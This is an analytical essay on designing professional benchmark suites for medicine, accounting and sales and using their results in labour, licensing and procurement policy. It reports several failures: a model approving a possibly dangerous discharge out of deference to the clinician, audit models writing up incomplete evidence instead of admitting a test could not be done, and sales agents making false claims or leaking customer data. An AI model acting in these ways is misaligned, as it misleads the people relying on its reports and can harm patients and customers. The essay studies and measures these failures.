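A paperwork request can contain a diagnosis. In one DAYJOB task, an urgent care clinician is about to send a patient home with prednisone, a steroid, for "textbook Bell's Palsy", and first asks for a quick read of the lab results.

Bell's palsy is a usually harmless weakness of one side of the face, including the forehead. A stroke can look similar but typically spares the forehead, because both halves of the brain control it. The notes on the face don't cover the forehead or whether the eyelids close. Only two of the folder's nine PDFs are clinically relevant. They mention slightly slurred speech, and neck pain on the right after moving heavy furniture. Together these facts raise the possibility of an arterial dissection, a tear in the wall of a neck artery that can send clots to the brain.

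According to Finley and colleagues, the rubric requires the response to:

- challenge the diagnosis of Bell's palsy;
- hold back the prednisone until doctors have ruled out a dissection or another interruption of the brain's blood supply;
- recommend urgent transfer to an emergency department that can treat strokes.

The fatal error is approving the discharge, which GPT-5.6 Sol did even though its written reasoning noted that facial weakness with neck pain could come from a blood vessel. It then concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary." A Grok model connected the neck pain with the incomplete examination and advised keeping the patient for vascular imaging. The GPT model evidently had the medical knowledge but failed because it deferred to the person asking.

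The human time for this task is unknown. The shortest time DAYJOB let its writers choose was one to two hours, which is probably much too long. An experienced emergency doctor might need 15 minutes to get through the files and write a short note, and a careless one could approve the labs in five. To measure it, a team would time urgent-care doctors who don't know the patient on the same nine PDFs. It would have to mix the task with ordinary cases in which the diagnosis is right, or the doctors would soon start looking for a wrong diagnosis.

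The task also shows a limit of medical suites, which can test whether a system asks somebody to examine the forehead but not whether it could examine the forehead itself. Suite builders can already time human baseliners on appeals, summaries, referral letters and chart reviews, and grade the work with rubrics. A time horizon measured on these tasks would cover only a doctor's desk work, so it wouldn't show how well AI practises medicine.

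## What would a suite measure in accounting and sales?

Of the four professions, accounting is the most like software work, because much of it has a right answer that a program can check. In sales, the customer decides whether the work succeeds, and customers turn down even good salespeople most of the time. It therefore seems feasible to measure a time horizon for much of accounting, but in sales only for the research and writing around a deal.

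### Accounting tasks from seconds to days

| Task | Rough human time | Finished work | Main difficulty for a suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding a transaction | 10 seconds to 2 minutes | The right account for a payment | Too easy to separate the best systems |
| Reconciliation | 1 to 4 hours | Differences between two records, with explanations | Two records can agree and both be wrong |
| Audit workpaper | 2 to 12 hours | Tests, evidence and conclusions | Deciding which evidence is good enough |
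| Tax return | 30 minutes to 40 hours | A return ready to file | Only the taxpayer knows some of the facts |
| Month-end close | 1 to 5 days | Final balances for the month | Errors from earlier months carry over |

The workpaper times are auditors' estimates from *FinancialAuditBench*. The others are planning guesses for an accountant who is new to the client.

Digits, which sells accounting software, now treats human-level accuracy at coding transactions as available from any standard model. This is more believable because the company would rather sell its own specialised product. Models still make errors on slightly harder work. Chun, finance chief of the software company DualEntry, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79% on 101 workflows such as creating a journal entry or reconciling a bank statement, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

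Reconciliation is harder to grade automatically than it looks, because two totals can match even when the books contain a mistake. In one *APEX-Accounting* task (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's list of costs it had paid on clients' behalf showed a balance of zero, and so did its general ledger. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded \$23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as money to recover from a client. The folder included a document that showed the error, but the model never opened it.

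### Books, audits and tax returns

Mercor and the finance company Ramp built APEX-Accounting, a set of 160 month-end bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, found that models did well on them, and kept the companies on whose tasks models did worst. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how models do on ordinary bookkeeping. Independent accountants re-solved 20 tasks and disagreed with the reference answers on only three of 276 criteria, but the paper doesn't report how long the tasks took them.

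The best recent test for individual tax returns is *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, which uses 55 invented taxpayers. An older suite, *TaxCalcBench* (2025), supplied every fact at the start and required each line to match exactly. In TaxLab, the AI system gets only some of the facts and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest. This is a fairly safe use of simulation because the taxpayer only has to state facts and doesn't need to be persuaded of anything.

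Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers corporate tax research. These are the best scores on all four kinds of work, though the two figures in a row may come from different models:

| Work | Best score with partial credit | Best share fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Month-end bookkeeping, hard tasks | 56% | 10% |
| Audit workpapers | 96% | 71% |
| Individual tax returns | 92% | 64% |
| Corporate tax research | 78% | 49% |

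Calculation is the easier part of the corporate tax work. The best score was 88% on questions about figures, compared with 73% on forms and filings and 71% on disputes with the tax authorities.

Vals AI marks about 40% of its criteria as essential, and an answer that misses one of them scores zero. This prevents mostly correct but useless answers from earning credit, but it also means that one missed criterion can reduce an otherwise good answer to zero. One public question asks whether New York and California refund a tax credit that exceeds a partner's tax bill. Twelve of 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those missed how New York treats a partner with credits from several businesses, which the question doesn't directly ask about. A second expert should have to agree before a criterion becomes essential.

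Accounting experts agree with one another more often than lawyers or doctors do. When three experts graded the same criteria for APEX-Accounting, pairs of them agreed 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the lawyers who graded legal research.

### Do longer audit workpapers defeat AI?

*FinancialAuditBench* offers a rare chance to look for a success curve in accounting. It has 45 tasks in which an AI system fills in a workpaper, and its authors report the pass rate for each type, averaged over 11 models:

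| Workpaper | Auditors' estimate | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 2 to 4 hours | 95% |
| Fixed assets | 2 to 4 hours | 54% |
| Cash | 3 to 5 hours | 56% |
| Debt | 3 to 5 hours | 52% |
| Accounts payable | 4 to 6 hours | 68% |
| Risky journal entries | 6 to 10 hours | 17% |
| Accounts receivable | 6 to 10 hours | 4% |
| Revenue | 8 to 12 hours | 8% |

A line through the midpoints of these ranges has a slope of about 2.5 per doubling of human time, four times METR's average for software. It crosses 50% at about four and a half hours and 80% at about three. With only eight points, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4, but even 1 is far steeper than the MIT survey's 0.05 for business and financial jobs. This adds to the suspicion that the survey's short prompts flattened its curves.

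The three longest types may be hard for reasons other than length, however. To test revenue, for example, an auditor may have to trace a sale through an order, an invoice and a shipping record. Two types with the same estimated time have pass rates of 95% and 54%, so something besides length matters. The suite also has only about six workpapers of each type, all from the same template. A better test would vary the length within one type, by giving auditors and AI systems 10, 40 or 160 sales to check.

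A horizon measured on these tasks would also depend on how long the models think. GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 71% at its highest. That difference would make its horizon 11 times as long with a slope of 0.6, but less than twice as long with a slope of 2.5.

The auditors who reviewed the models' mistakes found that when the evidence for a test was missing, models often wrote up whatever they had instead of stating that they couldn't do the test. They also found that models accepted the client's own list of cash receipts where an auditor would want the bank statement. A rubric can catch both errors, provided an experienced auditor decides which evidence is good enough.

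### When each month builds on the last

Almost all these tasks start from correct records, whereas real bookkeeping builds on the previous month's books, including any mistakes in them. AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose built in 2025, tested how models handle this, using a year of data from a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month but got worse as the year went on. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still worth copying.

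Suppose a company pays \$12,000 in January for a year's insurance, and the AI system records the whole amount as a January expense. January's profit is then \$11,000 too low, and every later month's is \$1,000 too high. At the end of June, the books are missing \$6,000 of insurance that the company has paid for but not yet used. A separate task covering June would start from the correct balance, so the January mistake couldn't affect it.

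Even rare errors add up if nobody fixes them. If a system has a 95% chance of closing each month without a new error, and old errors stay in the books, it has a 54% chance of finishing the year with correct balances. On average, only 73% of months end with correct balances. If the system also finds and fixes old errors half the time each month, that share levels off at about 90%. A task that chains the months together can therefore test whether a system checks its own earlier work, which separate tasks can't do.

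Real runs can be less orderly than this calculation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulation in which models manage a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop of errors from which it rarely recovered. Running out of memory didn't appear to be the cause. Models can also neglect bookkeeping. In a simulated company from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), GPT-5.4 went 26 months without closing the books. It then relied on last month's cash figure, which was \$3 million too high, to decide that the company was safe. *CEO-Bench* (2026) makes the test harder with investments that pay off only much later.

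Twelve monthly closes of ten hours each shouldn't automatically count as one 120-hour task, because twelve accountants could sort most of the transactions at the same time, and only the balances have to pass from month to month. A suite could run each month twice, once starting from the system's own books and once from corrected ones. The gap between the two pass rates would measure the damage from earlier mistakes. Researchers should time accountants on late months as well as early ones, because they get faster as they learn a client's habits.

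### A share price in cents

The DAYJOB task with the mispriced South African share shows that a request calling for a lot of judgment can still depend largely on facts. A client wants its first fund reports today, and a colleague asks for a short memo on whether anything in the attached pack should stop the reports from going out. The pack has 13 files, including the firm's rules on price sources, several price lists, reports from the accounting system and two emails.

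Somebody had typed ten share prices from screenshots of Bloomberg, a financial data service. The screenshot for one company, Nerovexa, gives a price of 261.2 with the currency code ZAr, which means South African cents. The typed table has ZAR, which means rand. The accounting system therefore values each share at a hundred times its price, and a holding worth about \$260,000 appears as \$26 million.

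Finley and colleagues print six of the task's 20 criteria, which mix facts and judgment:

| What the memo must do | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|
| State that the Nerovexa price is in cents, not rand | Objective: the code is on the screen |
| Put the overstatement at about \$25.7 million | Objective: arithmetic |
| Notice that a Saudi bond's price comes from the wrong source | Objective, given the firm's rules |
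| Raise no false alarm about a share that has split | Mostly objective: the price and quantity are right |
| Advise holding the reports until somebody corrects the Nerovexa price | Judgment |
| Treat the typing of prices by hand as a weakness in the firm's controls | Judgment about a documented fact |

GPT-5.6 Sol recommended holding the reports, but for the wrong reasons. It found two smaller problems with price sources, which together understated the fund by \$132,000, and wrote that nothing else prevented the reports' release. After the firm fixed those, the client would have received reports that still contained the \$25.7 million error. A grader who checked only the recommendation would have passed the memo, but grading against the objective criteria reveals the failure.

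The human time for this task is unknown because DAYJOB publishes only an average estimate for finance. An accountant who starts by looking for unusually large holdings might find the error in minutes, while one who starts with the rules on price sources might take hours.

Suite builders can already time accountants on reconciliations, tax returns, audit workpapers and single month-end closes. Programs can check most of the figures, and experts can grade the accountant's conclusions. Timing a full year of closes, each building on the last, is also feasible but expensive. Questioning a finance director about suspicious revenue is much harder to include, because an auditor has to judge the answers and decide what to ask next.

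### What counts as a sales task

| Task | Rough working time | Finished work | Main difficulty for a suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prospects | 1 to 4 hours | A ranked list of companies, with reasons | A good prospect may never buy |
| Proposal | 3 to 15 hours | An offer with prices and terms | Buyers want different things |
| Sales call | 15 to 60 minutes | An agreed next step | Somebody has to play the buyer |
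| Negotiation | 2 to 10 hours, over weeks | Agreed terms | The result depends on the buyer's limits |
| Account recovery | 2 to 8 hours | A diagnosis and a plan to keep a customer | The customer may already have decided |

These times are also guesses, and they leave out waiting, which makes up most of a deal's calendar time. Even without the waiting, the human time for winning a deal is hard to define. If a salesperson spends six hours on each of ten deals and wins two, the time per win could be counted as the six hours spent on that deal or as 30 hours, the total divided by the two sales. More hours might not have won the other eight, because those customers had said no.

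The customer also largely determines how long the work takes. An eager buyer may sign after two hours of a salesperson's time, while a doubtful one may need twenty. Longer deals are harder partly because the buyers are more reluctant. And if even good salespeople win only one deal in ten, the success rate never reaches 50% for deals of any length, so closing deals has no 50% horizon.

Part of a salesperson's work does have right answers. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, tested 19 kinds of task in Salesforce customer databases, such as finding an invalid product combination in a quote. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse when it had to get information from a simulated user over several turns:

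| Customers in the database | Request complete at the start | Information spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 54% | 35% |
| Consumers | 58% | 30% |

Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failed conversations. The model hadn't obtained all the information it needed in nine of them, and the simulated user had made a mistake in only one. The scores are out of date, but comparing a system's results on the same tasks with and without a conversation is still a good way to measure how well it asks questions.

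### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Newer suites test selling itself. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) has 1,805 scenarios in financial services and consumer goods. It uses a language model trained to play the customer, partly because ordinary models tend to slip into the salesperson's role. One model judges how well the AI system sells, and another program estimates whether the customer intends to buy. In *SmartSalesBench* (2026), AI systems try to sell smartphones to 12 kinds of buyer instructed to resist, in conversations of up to 20 turns.

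Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, made a sale in 70.7% of its *SmartSalesBench* conversations. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that human chat staff on real shopping and travel websites sell to about 11% of the visitors who write to them. The products and settings differ, but the simulated buyers in *SmartSalesBench* very probably agree to buy too easily.

The choice of simulator can also change which model scores best. Tannenbaum cites a correlation of only 0.24 between models' scores with two simulated customers on the same English scenarios. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compared simulated customers with real conversations and payment records from a matchmaking service, warns that simulators reward pressure tactics too much, probably because real customers who dislike the pressure leave, while a language model keeps answering.

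Scores on one of these simulators, however, apparently reflect something that people learn by selling. Tannenbaum had 24 human salespeople sell to it, and those with at least five years' experience scored 6.88 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for those with one to three years, although the groups were small.

Before relying on a simulator, a team can test it on several hundred past conversations with known outcomes, stopping each one halfway and letting the simulator continue as the customer. If 11% of the real customers bought and 60% of the simulated ones do, the simulated customers are too easy to persuade. The team should also check that pressure puts off simulated customers as often as real ones, because a simulator could match the overall purchase rate and still reward pressure that would lose real customers.

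Negotiation is easier to simulate because a suite can give both sides private limits. Suppose the seller can't go below \$80,000 and the buyer can't pay more than \$100,000. A deal at \$95,000 is measurably better for the seller than one at \$83,000, and the pass mark could be the median price that human salespeople get from the same simulated buyer. Purchasing managers could play the buyer in a sample of the tasks to check the simulated one.

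### Selling to real customers

Field experiments use real buyers instead of simulated ones. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, an AI sales agent, and tested it on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of each site. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a 95% interval from 5% to 15%. On 20 sites with human chat staff, Javo sold to 11.26% of the people who wrote to it, compared with 11.20% for the staff.

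The company has an interest in these results. In the comparison with staff, visitors also saw different chat windows, so the people who chose to write may have differed. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages for Javo, so they are weak evidence about business deals that take months.

Earlier experiments, which Tannenbaum summarises, gave mixed results. In 2019, Luo and colleagues found that chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers did, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%. In 2025, Fang and colleagues found that a chatbot raised sales on a large retail platform by 16.3%, without more product returns. Javo identified itself as AI and still matched the staff. Customers may have got used to chatbots, or they may react differently in a chat about a sofa than on a call about a loan. Either way, simulated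 buyers should know they are dealing with an AI if real buyers would.

Real outcomes are too noisy for most suites. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing conversion rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many prospects:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 12% and 10%, $n$ is about 3,800. A salesperson who approaches 200 prospects a year would need 19 years to reach that number. Distinguishing 12% from 11% takes about 16,000 prospects per group. Javo's comparison with human staff covered about 93,000 people who wrote in, and its 95% interval still ran from 5% worse to 6% better. A busy website can reach sample sizes like these, but a company that sells factory equipment to 50 customers a year can't.

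### Penalising deception

A suite that scores only persuasion will reward lies. If an AI system says only two sofas are left, a simulated buyer can't check the warehouse, so the false claim works. Rules against such behaviour may not improve the sales score. Tannenbaum trained one version of Javo without examples of the rules it should follow, such as not inventing discounts. That version scored 7.13 on the simulated sales test and the full version scored 7.01, a difference within the margin of error. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, the version without the examples passed 58% of tasks, compared with 73% for the full version. A ranking by sales scores alone would put the less obedient version first.

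A suite should test confidentiality separately. Huang and colleagues asked models for other customers' details and internal company information, and the models almost never refused. An explicit warning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from under 1% to 24%, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. The test should include both forbidden and legitimate requests, so that a system can't pass by refusing everything.

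A sales attempt should fail if it contains a false claim about the product, an unauthorised discount, an invented deadline or another customer's data, even if the buyer is happy. Graders can check most of this against a product sheet and price list. Tannenbaum's audit of 5,000 conversations found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of those from a general-purpose model in the same role.

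Researchers can already time salespeople on prospect lists, proposals and account-recovery plans, using a fixed file for each customer. In a recovery task, a customer might complain about the price, while its usage records show that it stopped using the product when its only trained employee left. The rubric could require the plan to offer training without offering a discount that the salesperson has no authority to give. A suite could also include calls and negotiations, with the customer played by a trained actor or by a simulator that has passed a check against real customers, but it should report those results separately from results on written work. Researchers should measure the closing of real deals by conversion rates in a field experiment rather than on a success curve.

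## How could such suites inform policy?

A 50% time horizon on its own settles few of the decisions that governments face. A labour department wants to know where hiring may weaken. A medical board has to decide which tasks an AI system may do without a doctor checking, and a city buying an AI service needs to know what it costs once staff have corrected its mistakes. The same suite could help all of them, but each needs a different number from it:

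| Decision | Most useful number | Number that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When to expect pressure on jobs and training | Success at fixed task lengths, weighted by working time, and its yearly change | A 50% horizon read as the size of job AI can replace |
| What AI may do unsupervised in a licensed profession | Rate of serious errors, next to the rate for professionals | An average score or a 50% horizon |
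| Which AI services a public body should buy | Cost of each acceptable piece of work, including human review | The AI system's own price and speed |
| How fast AI is improving in general | Trends across several kinds of work | The newest model's position on one chart |

### From capability to employment

Several steps lie between an AI system's score and a lost job, and a suite measures only the first, which is whether the system can do the work. Suppose an AI system can do work that fills 40% of the hours at an accounting firm. The firm uses it for only half of that work, because some clients object and the firm's insurer won't cover the rest. Checking the results uses up 30% of the time saved. The firm then needs 14% fewer hours for the same work. If it lowers its prices and clients order 10% more work, it needs about 5% fewer hours than before. If they order 20% more, it needs about 3%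 more hours than before.

Only the 40% would come from a suite. The other figures depend on prices, liability and regulation, and some of them barely change as AI improves. If the law requires a licensed auditor to sign an audit, even a perfect system can't replace that auditor. The tasks in a job also change. When GDPval came out, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*) that people's jobs would consist of different tasks and that the direct effect on employment would be hard to track.

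Recent employment data support that caution. Dominski and colleagues compared US occupations between early 2023 and mid-2026, using language models' ratings of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Occupations whose ratings rose most did not lose jobs overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for every 12 points of extra increase on a 100-point scale. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs and from young people without a degree. Technical jobs, where AI capability grew most, contributed little, so a government that had ranked occupations only by AI capability would have planned to help the wrong people.

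Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. Accounting for remote work removes up to half of the decline, and studies of Nordic workers found little effect on young workers. Unemployment among young people who had already worked in these occupations didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers instead of dismissing staff.

Layoff figures would miss such a change. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. Those were 21% of the cuts counted, but the figure depends on the reasons employers choose to give and leaves out everyone they decided not to hire. At a Senate hearing in July, Justin Heck of the nonprofit Opportunity@Work warned that companies that automate the demanding parts of jobs may lose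 the people who would have become their managers (*Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, Roll Call, 2026). A professional suite could help at almost no extra cost by reporting AI success separately for the tasks that junior staff normally do.

Benefits that start automatically don't depend on a forecast, but they need a good trigger. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The US has passed that level only in deep recessions. If half of all American lawyers lost their jobs, the national rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Scores on a legal suite would give an earlier signal, but they shouldn't trigger benefits, because the lawyers might all still be employed. It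 makes more sense to use the scores to decide which occupations to monitor more closely, for example with monthly hiring data by age.

### Several years, or very little time?

Mertens and colleagues conclude from the MIT survey that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to job losses. They expect AI to keep improving gradually across many tasks. They estimate that if the recent pace continues, by 2030 the best models will complete 88 to 97% of the survey's tasks to the minimum acceptable standard. They call this a fast scenario because limits on computing power could slow progress.

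Others think there is much less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September that AI companies could automate AI research "any year now". He puts the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Time horizons in software have recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, horizons would grow 64-fold in two years, which is about how long it takes to change a law or education budget and start a new training course.

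Settling this disagreement requires measuring how much success rates rise in a year. Doubling times can't settle it, because a nearly flat success curve makes them short even when success rates rise slowly. On tasks that the best system completes half the time, success would reach about 60% a year later at the MIT survey's pace, but 86% with METR's average software slope of 0.6 and a doubling every four months. A team could tell these outcomes apart within a year by running each new model on the same suite of 50 such tasks, based on full case files.

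Gradual progress can still cause a sudden drop in employment if many employers wait for the same level of reliability. At the MIT pace, success on eight-hour tasks would rise from 67% in summer 2025 to 80% in spring 2027 and 95% in early 2031. A firm that reviews all AI output might cut its hiring at 80%, while one that can't tolerate mistakes might wait for 95%. The length of the window depends partly on employers. Researchers could ask them now what success rate would change their plans, then compare the answers with what the employers later do.

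The MIT projection also assumes that AI keeps improving at its past pace. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which claims that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right and the effect spreads beyond Anthropic, the projection is too slow, and the gains on a professional suite should grow each year.

Some policies make sense on either view. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace is no excuse for failing to help workers today. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), a task force organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia wants governments and employers to design or carry out its 19 recommendations, ideally within 12 to 24 months. A new suite could easily take a year to build,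 so its results would come too late to help them decide whether to start such programmes, but in time to help them decide which occupations to cover.

### What may AI do unsupervised?

A licensing board cares more about harm than about average performance. A discharge summary with a missing heading and one with a tenfold overdose may both fail a strict rubric, so the board needs a separate figure for the rate of serious errors. It needs the same figure for doctors who did the tasks under the same conditions, since they make serious errors too. It also needs to consider that one widely used system may repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics, whereas doctors' mistakes vary.

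A suite of 100 tasks is far too small to show that a system is safe. If the system makes no serious errors in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would have to complete about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Using an 80% or 98% horizon doesn't solve the problem, because serious and trivial failures count the same in both. The board could use a suite to reject a system, but before approving one it would need a much larger test on a narrow kind of work, followed by checks on real cases.

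A state could make its permission equally narrow. It might let an AI system write appeals to insurers without review, but require it to call a doctor whenever the chart casts doubt on the diagnosis. The test would then have to include such charts and measure how often the system calls a doctor when it should.

Where the rules require supervision, the board should test the AI system and its supervisor together. If a system makes serious errors in 5% of files and a reviewer catches four out of five, 1% of files go out with a serious error. If the reviewer comes to trust the system and catches only half, the share rises to 2.5%. Planting known errors in a few files would show how well reviewers still catch them after months of seeing mostly correct work from the system.

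### What does an AI service really cost?

OpenAI found that models completed GDPval's tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. As Axios points out, those figures cover only the models' running time and price, and leave out the human work needed to use them. A public body should compare the cost of the whole process. Write $a$ for the price of an AI attempt, $r$ for the cost of reviewing it, $h$ for the cost of having a person do the work, and $p$ for the AI system's success rate. If the reviewer spots every failure and a person then starts again from scratch, an acceptable piece of work costs on average

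$$C = a + r + (1-p)\,h$$

Suppose the person's work costs \$400, the AI attempt \$4 and the review \$100. At a 60% success rate, the average cost is \$264, so the agency saves about a third instead of 99%. If the success rate is below 26%, using the system costs more than doing without it. If reviews take twice as long, the system has to succeed 51% of the time to break even. With \$100 reviews and a 60% success rate, if the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs the agency \$5,000, the average cost is \$448, which is more than the person's work costs.

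An agency can measure most of these figures in a trial on its own closed files, where the law allows it. It should choose the files itself, because a supplier would pick cases that suit its product. With 50 files, a measured success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between bidders could be due to chance. The contract should also require a new trial whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, since a model that is better on average may be worse at this agency's work.

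### Tracking AI progress in general

Professional suites could show whether AI progress on software tasks carries over to other work. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but Newsroom America explains that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Comparing accounting with law would be useful because programs can check much of the work in accounting but little of it in law. If success rates rose equally fast in both, gains probably carry over. If they rose much faster in accounting, METR's software trend would be a poor guide to most office work.

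Governments and campaigners currently rely on that software trend. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen write that METR's chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. METR also gives evidence to Congress directly. In Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president tells senators that they need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. The chart's influence is a good reason to have more than one such measure, because a mistake in METR's task selection or human completion times can mislead everyone who relies on the chart.

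Official evaluators could also supply such suites, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office mainly deal with security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of them appears to have published a suite of legal, medical, accounting or sales tasks timed on professionals. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a review would be a convenient time to run a professional suite, because the results could give the government some notice before employers get the model.

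### What Congress and the states propose

Several bills would have the government collect better data on AI and jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and employment in the year to March 2026. It questions whether anyone can reliably make some of the measurements the bills require, such as attributing layoffs to AI.

The closest thing to a plan for professional suites is the U.S. Congress' *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), a bipartisan bill from December 2025. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a prize competition for benchmarks of how well AI can automate or assist with tasks and occupations. Judges would have to check whether models may have seen a test in training or will soon reach its maximum score. Grants could pay for rubrics, independent replication and checks on whether graders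 agree. The bill doesn't call for timing professionals on the tasks.

The bill authorises \$7 million for this work through 2030. By the earlier budget estimates, building one suite for each of the four professions would cost about \$4.4 million. The funding could therefore pay for all four, but might not be enough to keep them difficult enough for new models until 2030.

Another part of the bill would help show whether such suites are worth the money. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, covering the next two, four and eight years. Each forecast would be a range, and the department would later compare its accuracy with that of simpler methods, such as extending a trend. Forecasters could prepare one version with a suite's results and one without. If the results didn't improve the forecasts, the suite would not have served its purpose under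 the bill, though it might still be useful to licensing boards and buyers.

Other proposals would collect data on AI use, which would help track the later steps between capability and employment. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let AI companies and their large customers give the Labor Department summaries of the tasks people use AI for. Participation would be voluntary, the data would be at least 91 days old, and the published figures couldn't identify any company. The data would probably be incomplete and come from companies that expect to look good. New York's legislature has passed a stricter bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, and in August 2026 its sponsors were urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

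Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who reintroduce them could add a requirement to time professionals on tasks, and funding to update O\*NET. A September 2026 bill for a national workforce strategy leaves O\*NET reform for later (Rijo, 2026, *Budd and Blunt Rochester bill seeks one plan for \$250bn*). This delay is unfortunate, because a few survey questions could provide the working-time weights that O\*NET lacks.

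### Who should build the suites?

Companies with an interest in the results built several of today's suites. OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models it tests. Surge AI built DAYJOB and Mercor built the APEX suites, and *How to game the METR plot* lists both companies among the vendors a developer could hire to get more training examples of particular tasks. A developer may prefer tasks that its models do well, while a data vendor has an incentive to choose tasks that models do badly, since low scores suggest that developers need to buy more data. Either can influence the results through its choice of tasks without falsifying anything. Conflicts of interest don't always decide the result, though. When GDPval came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat OpenAI's own models.

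University suites also have funders. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company paid for the MIT survey. Every suite should disclose its funders and whether any of them saw the tasks or results before publication.

Developers may train models to the test no matter who builds the suite. Witkin identified 35 groups of related tasks in METR's first suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. This probably had little effect on METR's results, since most models' horizons changed little without the public tasks. Training on similar tasks is harder to detect, and it isn't always cheating, because a model trained on thousands of lease reviews may really be better at reviewing leases. To check whether it is, an evaluator could have lawyers with no connection to the suite write new lease-review tasks each year, and compare the model's gains on the old and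 new tasks.

A public body such as NIST could maintain a suite for years without having to please AI companies, and its results would carry authority with regulators. But governments are slow. Under the PREPARE Act, the prize competition could start as late as 270 days after the bill becomes law. If building a suite then took a year, AI horizons would have doubled about five times by the time it was finished, assuming they grew at the recent pace for software tasks. Political pressure is also a danger. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

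An independent nonprofit or university can move faster, as METR has, and can publish results that a government dislikes. It still needs money and, to test models before release, developers' cooperation. A group that relies on a few donors or on early access to models may hesitate to offend those donors or developers. Funding for several years at a time would help, as would a rule that developers can correct factual errors before publication but can't delay or block it.

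Professional associations know what competent work looks like and can recruit experienced people to do the timed tasks. But their members' incomes are at stake, so a bar association could be tempted to set a pass mark that no AI system can reach. As a safeguard, the association could set the mark before it sees any AI scores and then apply it to its members' own work, since a mark that most lawyers fail is too high.

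Keeping tasks secret helps stop developers from training models directly on them, but makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise the tasks. The case for secrecy is stronger when a high score brings a licence or a government contract, because developers then have much more to gain from preparing for the test. Regulators should therefore keep their approval tests separate from the suites that researchers use to follow trends, and let auditors independent of the testing body inspect both.

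The most practical arrangement is probably for government to fund the suites, an independent body to hold the tasks and run the tests, and professional associations to nominate the experts. Developers and data vendors could contribute tasks, as long as others choose which to use and report scores with and without those tasks.
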